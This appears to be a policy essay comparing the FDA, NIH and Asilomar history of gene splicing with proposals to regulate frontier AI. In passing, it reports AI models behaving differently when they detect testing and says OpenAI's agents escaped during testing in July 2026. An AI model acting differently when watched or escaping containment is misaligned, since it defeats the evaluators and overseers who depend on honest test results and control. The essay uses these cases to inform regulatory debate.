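Insulin made in bacteria has the same amino acid sequence as human insulin. The FDA's reviewers still treated it as a new drug that needed a full application, although the agency did not publish this as a general policy until June 1986. A former FDA reviewer, writing for the Cato Institute, stresses that officials saw gene splicing as a refinement of familiar methods and reviewed the insulin in five months, when the average for new drugs was 30.5 months. The two accounts are compatible because the FDA required complete evidence but did not create a separate, slower procedure for genetic engineering.

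The formal review took only about a ninth of the 50 months between Lilly's agreement with Genentech and the approval. Producing enough insulin and testing it took most of the time. Chance and Frank recall in *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin* that Lilly at first needed many 10-litre batches to collect a few milligrams. In October 1979 the RAC let Lilly use 150-litre tanks, and by July 1981 the company had completed a 40,000-litre batch.

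Lilly could legally have ignored the RAC, but it needed FDA approval to sell its insulin in the United States. That probably made it more willing to cooperate with the RAC as well. The FDA belonged to the same government department as the NIH, which oversaw the RAC, and Lilly had little reason to defy one agency while seeking a decision worth many millions of dollars from the other.

Moving abroad would not have helped Lilly much. The first volunteers received the insulin at Guy's Hospital in London in July 1980, outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but Britain and West Germany had their own approval systems. Both approved Humulin shortly before the United States did.

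### Investors and large partners

Approval made small biotechnology companies dependent on large ones. Genentech knew how to put an insulin gene into bacteria, but Lilly had the factories, the insulin chemists and the staff to run trials in several countries. Lilly therefore sold the drug, and Genentech collected royalties. Genentech first sold a drug under its own name in 1985, when the FDA approved its human growth hormone.

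Investors also had to plan around the FDA. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, explained in 2001 that gene therapy companies had no revenue and had to fund their research by persuading investors that the FDA would eventually approve a product. In May 1987 an FDA advisory panel declined to recommend Activase, Genentech's clot-dissolving drug, and the company's shares lost about a quarter of their value. The FDA approved the drug that November.

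This gave companies a financial reason to collect good evidence, which the NIH Guidelines never did. It also delayed a useful product. In early 1985 the FDA learned that three young people had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, after treatment with growth hormone from the glands of corpses. The agency had that hormone withdrawn in May and sped up approval of the bacterial version, which could not carry the disease. Junod puts the eventual number of cases at 33 in the United States, 35 in Britain and 74 in France, which kept using the older hormone for longer.

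### L-tryptophan and engineered foods

A better test of the argument is a case in which an engineered product did not need approval. In autumn 1989, doctors in New Mexico saw patients with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. All had been taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid that shops sold as a food supplement and many people took to help them sleep. The illness, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, affected more than 1,500 Americans and killed at least 37.

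Investigators traced most cases to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, which used genetically engineered bacteria. The company had introduced a new strain that produced more tryptophan and, at about the same time, had reduced the amount of carbon it used to filter the product. Affected batches contained traces of several unusual impurities, but scientists have never agreed on which of them caused the illness or which change was to blame. A few cases seem to predate the new strain, and some researchers suspect that large doses of tryptophan are harmful in themselves. The outbreak is therefore poor evidence for the dangers of gene splicing, though it is good evidence that a new way of making an old product can cause harm.

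Drug approval might have prevented the illnesses, because drug makers must tell the FDA about important manufacturing changes, and reviewers might have asked about the new impurities. A trial would have been a less reliable safeguard. If the contaminated product made one user in 1,000 ill, a trial in which 243 people took it would have had only about a 22% chance of including a case. Congress nevertheless kept supplements exempt from premarket approval in a 1994 law.

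The FDA decided in May 1992 that most foods from engineered plants would not need its approval. It required approval only if the engineering added something significantly different from what people already ate. Developers were responsible for safety and could choose whether to consult the agency first. Calgene asked for a thorough review of its slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in 1994. Consulting the FDA became normal practice. In January 2001 the agency proposed making companies notify it 120 days before selling an engineered food, but it never finalized the rule.

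Engineered foods are the best evidence against the claim that biotechnology companies were careful only because the law required approval. Developers consulted the FDA voluntarily, and no confirmed outbreak of illness has followed. But they also had commercial reasons to consult it, since farmers and food companies would have been wary of a crop the FDA had not reviewed. Many of these crops also needed permission from the USDA or the EPA.

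### Before the first human trial

Even for drugs, the FDA had little say until a company wanted to test something on people. It played no part when UCSF scientists used an uncertified plasmid in 1977, or when a Biogen technician poured engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982. Its reviewers did consider whether Lilly's production strain could survive outside the factory (it needed too many special nutrients to do so), but by then biologists had been working with such bacteria for years. If E. coli K-12 had been dangerous, drug approval would have come too late to protect laboratory workers or people living nearby.

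Drug approval explains much of the safety of early biotechnology medicines, but not the lack of laboratory disasters. That probably owed more to the weakness of the E. coli K-12 strain, and perhaps something to the NIH Guidelines.

### Who could see the gene therapy reports

Gene therapy brought the FDA's legal powers into conflict with the NIH's tradition of openness. At first, a trial at an institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research needed approval from both agencies. In 1996 the NIH proposed leaving approval to the FDA. Of the public comments on the proposal, 23 were in favour and 24 against, according to the NIH's notice of November 1996. All eleven from industry were in favour, and all six from patient and consumer groups were against. The NIH made the change in a notice of October 1997, but researchers still had to tell it at once about any "serious adverse event", such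 as a death or an unplanned stay in hospital.

Many serious adverse events in gene therapy trials went unreported to the NIH until it asked for them. In November 1999, two months after Jesse Gelsinger's death, BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) noted newspaper disclosures that the NIH had not been told of at least six other deaths of gene therapy patients. The NIH then asked for safety data from every trial that used the same kind of virus as Gelsinger's. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the NIH received reports of 691 serious adverse events, of which it had previously seen only 39, or less than 6%. The NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

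Most of the events came from the patients' underlying disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy or from known side effects such as fever, according to Patterson (2000), in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, testimony to the Senate by the NIH official in charge. Many of the patients were already very ill, and the NIH wanted to hear about every serious event, whatever the cause. The figures therefore do not mean that researchers had hidden hundreds of injuries from gene therapy. But they do undermine the idea that a funding condition is enough, because most researchers failed to report even though the NIH could have cut off their institution's money for all recombinant DNA research.

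The reporting duty came from the NIH Guidelines, although California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* describes it as federal law. The FDA's separate reporting rules did have the force of law, but they covered fewer events, only those that were serious, unexpected and possibly due to the treatment. The FDA kept these reports confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether researchers obeyed its rules any better than the NIH's.

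This confidentiality became the main point of dispute. An NIH working group concluded in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that researchers should keep reporting directly to the NIH, because the NIH would have to keep any report passed on by the FDA secret unless the company agreed to release it. Some members disagreed and thought that a second set of reports caused confusion without making patients safer. The group also recommended that nobody treat serious adverse events as trade secrets. Patterson told the senators that some companies had been labelling their reports proprietary to keep them from the public.

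In December 2000 the NIH proposed to make the reports public. BIO replied that this would be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act and an unconstitutional taking of property. It argued that a competitor could use the reports to work out how many patients a company had enrolled and how far its trial had progressed. It also warned that people would misread raw reports. In one case, the staff of Representative Henry Waxman had suggested that gene therapy had killed 38 of the 48 patients in a lung cancer trial, but a later review attributed none of the deaths to the treatment. BIO wanted government employees to study the reports in confidence and publish regular summaries.

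The warning about misreading was reasonable, and the working group also preferred to publish analysed data. The objection about trade secrets was weaker as policy, whatever its legal merits, because someone deciding whether to join a trial has a much stronger claim to know about deaths in similar trials than a company has to hide its rate of progress.

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to supply edited versions of their gene therapy data for publication. BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* noted that this would end the agency's practice of releasing almost nothing about drugs still in trials. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the principle in its *Comments Concerning Disclosure of Information on Investigational Products*, while BIO doubted that editing would remove everything sensitive. The FDA did nothing with the proposal for almost sixteen years,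 then withdrew it, calling its earlier concerns "outdated" (Brennan 2016, *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Public Disclosure of Info*). In April 2019 the NIH ended its own reviews of gene therapy trials because they duplicated the FDA's, and it stopped accepting safety reports (NIH 2019).

A 2007 law requires companies to post summary results, including serious adverse events, for many trials in a public registry. But it exempts phase 1 trials, which made up 89% of the gene therapy trials registered with the NIH in 2000. The FDA, which has the power to stop a dangerous trial, became the only agency receiving adverse event reports, although it disclosed less to the public than the NIH had.

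### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several people have proposed a similar requirement for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, drew on the FDA's methods to argue that developers should have to show a regulator that their most powerful models are safe. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

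Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would work poorly for advanced AI, partly because it is hard to define the product and to know what harms to look for.

Humulin's reviewers knew what to measure, because doctors agreed on what insulin was for. No comparable test exists for a general-purpose AI model. A regulator could test for particular dangers instead, such as whether the model helps a novice to make a pathogen. Such tests would be useful, but they would cover only the dangers someone had thought of, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

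A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use for a regulator to approve. Drug approval has a milder form of this problem, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered. The usual remedy is to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. AI companies could also monitor models that they run on their own computers, but a company that lets people download a model cannot easily withdraw it.

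Risk inside the company is harder to deal with. A drug harms nobody until someone takes it, so requiring approval before the first human trial is early enough. For AI, requiring approval before sale would be too late to stop incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing. The closest equivalent to the FDA's permission for human trials would be permission to give a new model access to the internet or to use it in building its successor. Requiring that permission would involve officials in a company's everyday research, which the FDA never did.

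Requiring approval for AI models might also protect the largest companies from competition. Genentech needed Lilly partly because getting a drug approved took so much money and experience, and a small AI company might likewise have to sell its model to a larger one. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies. Delay would still hurt AI companies more than drug companies, because patents protect a successful drug for years after approval, whereas a leading AI model may have better rivals within months. Even a review as quick as Humulin's could take up much of the time when the model is most valuable.

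None of these objections rules out approval, but together they favour a narrow review for a few severe dangers, beginning before the company itself uses the model widely. The gene therapy dispute suggests that the law should also specify from the start which safety reports the public may see. Otherwise, companies are likely to claim that all of them are trade secrets.

### What governments require in late 2026

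The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require approval before release. For some high-risk uses, it provides for a check before sale, which the company usually carries out itself.

The US federal government has relied on agreements with developers to test unreleased general-purpose models, and state laws require safety plans and incident reports rather than approval. American law is stricter about some narrow uses. A company that sells AI software to detect a disease in medical scans usually needs the FDA's clearance, and the agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

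China comes closest to requiring approval for general-purpose AI systems. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment deals largely with prohibited content, such as political material, and less with whether the model could escape control or help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so, much like drug approval, they do not cover research before release.

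## Whether the precedent carries over to AI companies that do not depend on public research money

In a 2008 *Nature* essay about genetics, Paul Berg remarked that most gene-splicing scientists of the 1970s worked in public institutions. Quartz added the contrast with AI, where most scientists work for private companies. But Berg also argued more generally that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

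If Berg is right, AI developers have already missed their chance to copy the biologists. The NIH could enforce its rules only by withholding grants, and an AI company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose. Most of the other conditions that helped in the 1970s are also missing. State laws are the best replacement so far because they apply to companies regardless of who funds them, but they mostly require companies to publish and follow safety plans that the companies write themselves.

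### Who compares AI with Asilomar, and why

People often cite Asilomar to argue for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training, for six months, any systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) presented the open letter as a repeat of the Berg letter.

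Eleven people signed the Berg letter, and the pause held everywhere. More than 30,000 signed the AI letter (Blue and Hogan, 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*), but no leading developer paused. The signers of the Berg letter included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up experiments they could have done themselves, whereas few signers of the AI letter had a large training run to postpone.

Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked in *The Asilomar Conference* whether early work on AI safety was hopelessly ambitious. Grace listed six features that made such work look unpromising and checked whether Asilomar had shared them. The biologists had also faced a fairly new danger that was hard to assess and gave them few chances to learn from mistakes. But eminent scientists led their effort, which dealt with experiments that were already planned.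 Grace found no sign that the biologists had prepared for anything 15 years away.

Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) noted, in introducing a radio item about the biologists, that by October 2026 some leaders of the AI race were themselves calling for a slowdown. The danger is also no longer distant, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

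Blue and Hogan treat the comparison as a warning. They criticise a 2017 conference at Asilomar where the Future of Life Institute produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. They object that the organisers chose the guests, the public had no say in the agenda, and wealthy people and institutions with money in AI ran the process. They also argue that speculation about superintelligence distracted people from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Their objection to who controlled the process has held up better than their objection to speculation, since some of the dangers that looked remote in 2017 have begun to appear.

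Blue and Hogan also recall a follow-up meeting held in 2000 on Asilomar's legacy. The participants, many of them organisers of the original conferences, agreed that the model no longer suited even biology, because opinions had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

The Asilomar Process is the latest attempt to revive the name. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts, including people from AI companies, to the same conference grounds to discuss nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers in 1975 had kept biological weapons off the agenda. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles. The second would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human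 control. The fourth calls for AI developers to assess new abilities before release, consider whether those abilities make weapons easier to obtain, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.

The organisers want a standing forum in which developers and security experts decide together which abilities need limits. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. A forum could help with the first problem but would do less about the second, because the principles contain no penalty for a company that ignores them.

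### Seven conditions compared

| Condition that helped in the 1970s | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| A public funder able to set rules | Fails |
| Companies that depended on universities | Fails |
| A small field | Holds for leading developers, fails for researchers |
| Low capital needs | Fails, though this may make oversight easier |
| Time to write rules | Fails |
| Hazards that proved smaller than feared | Unknown for the worst hazards, fails for some others |
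| Little open rivalry between states | Fails |

David Baltimore told Grace that the NIH supplied more than 90% of research money at the time, so almost every biologist had to follow its rules. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also agreed to apply them. No public agency has comparable power over the leading AI companies, which pay for their own training runs. The 1974 pause did hold without pressure from a funder, but it was short.

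Biotechnology companies also needed the universities. Berg told Grace that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique, and that his department at Stanford ran a programme to teach industry scientists. AI companies still recruit from universities, but they have their own researchers and computers and can do the most advanced work without a university partner.

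Grace concludes that companies apparently always followed the NIH rules because of social pressure. Berg thought they followed them more faithfully than almost any university, since they could afford secure buildings and feared that neighbours would picket them. This is plausible, but Grace relied heavily on Berg and Baltimore, who both had ties to biotechnology companies, and the NIH had few ways to check compliance. The pressure from neighbours may not carry over to AI companies, because people living near a laboratory had a special reason to fear an escaped microbe, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere.

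The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that scientists would find a voluntary agreement far harder to reach than in 1975, because there were more of them and they competed harder. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting on biotechnology in 2025 fits this view. It gathered 300 people from six continents (Los Angeles Review of Books, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*), about twice as many as in 1975. They issued a set of "entreaties" (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*) but no joint statement (Bossu, 2025, *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*). However, the meeting also covered far more subjects than the one in 1975, so its size was probably not the only obstacle.

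AI has many more researchers than gene splicing had in 1975, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. An agreement among those companies could cover most frontier AI development in the United States, but it would be hard to reach because they are direct competitors and competition law may limit what they can promise one another.

Kleiner Perkins invested $100,000 in Genentech in 1976, roughly $600,000 in today's money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an initial investment and the second covers many years of spending by a large company. But a company with commitments on that scale has much more to lose from a long pause than Genentech had.

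High costs can also help a regulator, because a company that needs an enormous data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory that can make risky organisms. Once Boyer had described his method, so many laboratories could make them that nobody could have watched them all.

Berg believed that money changed politicians' minds in the 1970s. In an interview that Grace quotes, he says that talk of banning the research disappeared after Genentech was founded and first sold shares. The dates only partly support this. The main bills had failed by the end of 1978, almost two years before Genentech sold shares to the public, though its founding and the somatostatin announcement came early enough to have affected them. Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI despite the sums at stake, so a large industry does not make legislation impossible.

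The NIH issued its Guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar, and Humulin reached pharmacies six years after that. AI companies release new models much faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Detailed rules that took sixteen months to write might describe models that companies had already replaced.

**Hazards.** The dangers that worried the biologists turned out to be close to non-existent, in Grace's judgement. This was fortunate, but it makes the episode a poor test of their precautions. Grace gives an example to explain why. Suppose that an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance:

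- If each escape gives people a stomach ache, there are half as many outbreaks.
- If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the procedures delay the disaster by only about a month.

The biologists never had to find out which dangers their rules could handle. The weakened E. coli they relied on was also less safe than they had believed.

Some of the hazards of AI are already real. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, as Herzog and colleagues recount. Nobody knows whether the worst fears, such as a permanent loss of human control, will prove exaggerated. The NIH could relax its rules because biologists learned that E. coli K-12 was harmless, but AI policy cannot depend on a similar discovery.

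In the 1970s many countries borrowed American or British safeguards. International restraint was less complete than it looked, because the Soviet Union was secretly building a biological weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering, but this did not shape the American debate. Rivalry with China, by contrast, is central to the argument about AI. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A pause confined to the United States could therefore use up the American lead fairly quickly.

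### Government as a customer

A government that does not pay for AI research may still buy AI products. It could refuse to buy from any developer that ignored safety rules, much as the White House's November 2026 policy requires federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates two weaknesses in this idea.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep its products out of military systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full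 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

The government has a serious argument that an army needs to know its equipment will work, and the appeals court accepted that a supplier's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide what the armed forces may do. But the case shows that a buyer can use its power to remove safety limits as well as to impose them. The NIH made its 1976 rules stricter than the Asilomar terms, but a military customer has other priorities.

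The other weakness is that the Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million, while the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, according to Fortune. The designation could cost the company more than the contract was worth, because it may also affect what military contractors buy. Even so, the government has far less leverage over Anthropic than the NIH had over biologists who received nearly all their research money from it. A smaller AI company that sold mainly to the government would be easier to influence, but it is less likely to be building the most powerful models.

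### Three state laws

A statute can reach a company that wants nothing from the government. Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, which The Paypers describes in *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*:

| Law | In force from | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
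| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The 1976 NIH Guidelines specified the precautions each experiment needed, but these laws leave most of the choice of precautions to the company. A weak framework may therefore satisfy them as long as the company publishes and follows it.

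The laws still create a legal duty to report serious incidents, whereas companies that followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily could choose whether to report bad news to the NIH. The Illinois audits may be the most important requirement, because an independent auditor can check whether a company follows its plan, and Stanford's patent licences included no such check.

Fines are unlikely to worry the largest companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Cambridge's fines for biology laboratories were small too, but the city could also close a laboratory or refuse it a permit. None of the three AI laws requires developers to have a permit, so officials cannot withdraw one.

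The state laws may also not last. President Trump tried to limit states' power over AI with an order in December 2025, and Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker national one. Fredrickson worried about a patchwork of local rules in the 1970s, and AI companies have some grounds for the same complaint, since they may soon have to report a single incident to several states under different deadlines.

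### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

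The company has also paused releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its position in the race while its rivals keep training and its own smaller experiments continue. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of better security. If that security prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay will have been worthwhile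 even if it hardly slows the field.

In 1974 the biologists all stopped, whereas a pause by a single AI company depends on that company's judgement, which is a weak safeguard even when its leaders mean well. Grace reports that biologists tended to see the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg with the first objection, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. Yet according to Rost, voluntary commitments by AI companies are what govern the most capable systems in practice.

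Amodei does not want to rely on them. The essay also proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, and they include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In 1977 leading biologists lobbied against a law, whereas Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, is asking for one. The request also suits Anthropic commercially, since a law could impose on its rivals the delays it now bears alone, which is a reason to examine the details but not to reject the idea.

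Lifland welcomes the essay but thinks it asks for too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely, and the history of gene splicing is little help in estimating that. The biologists needed only about two years to satisfy most experts that K-12 was harmless.

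### The case for lighter rules

The same history can support lighter regulation. Because Congress never passed a recombinant DNA law, the NIH could exempt most work with E. coli K-12 by 1981 without waiting for Congress to act. If one of the 1977 bills had passed, companies might have spent years following precautions that nobody still thought necessary. Someone who holds this view would expect AI laws to keep precautions in force after the fears behind them had proved mistaken.

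Opponents of regulation also doubt that public alarm is a good guide to danger. In 2008 Berg asked whether conferences like Asilomar could help settle disputes over stem cells or genetically modified crops. The blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008) replied that the dangers of such technologies were "excessively dramatized yet insufficiently documented" and that ideological interests would probably hijack any such meeting.

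Rivalry with China adds an argument against AI regulation, one that the biologists of the 1970s did not face. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it even on national security grounds. Abiri argues that AI abilities spread so quickly that a country would be giving up lasting safety for a lead of a few months. Clear rules can also help companies plan, in Abiri's view, while weak ones make it easier for an enemy to misuse the technology. The argument about planning fits what happened in Cambridge, though much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, not AI. The argument about short leads is less decisive, because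 if an American lead lasts only months, even a modest delay could end it. That matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligent AI will keep its advantage.

The point about flexibility is the most persuasive of these, but it is mainly an argument about how to write a law. A legislature can let an agency adjust the requirements as evidence arrives, or set a date on which they expire unless it renews them.

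The history gives less support to waiting for harm before making any rules. The biologists learned that the risks were small while working under strict precautions, which they set after a pause and relaxed as the evidence came in. Those precautions also hindered experiments to measure the danger, as Fredrickson complained, so an AI law that slowed companies' riskiest work would need to leave safety researchers free to study that work.
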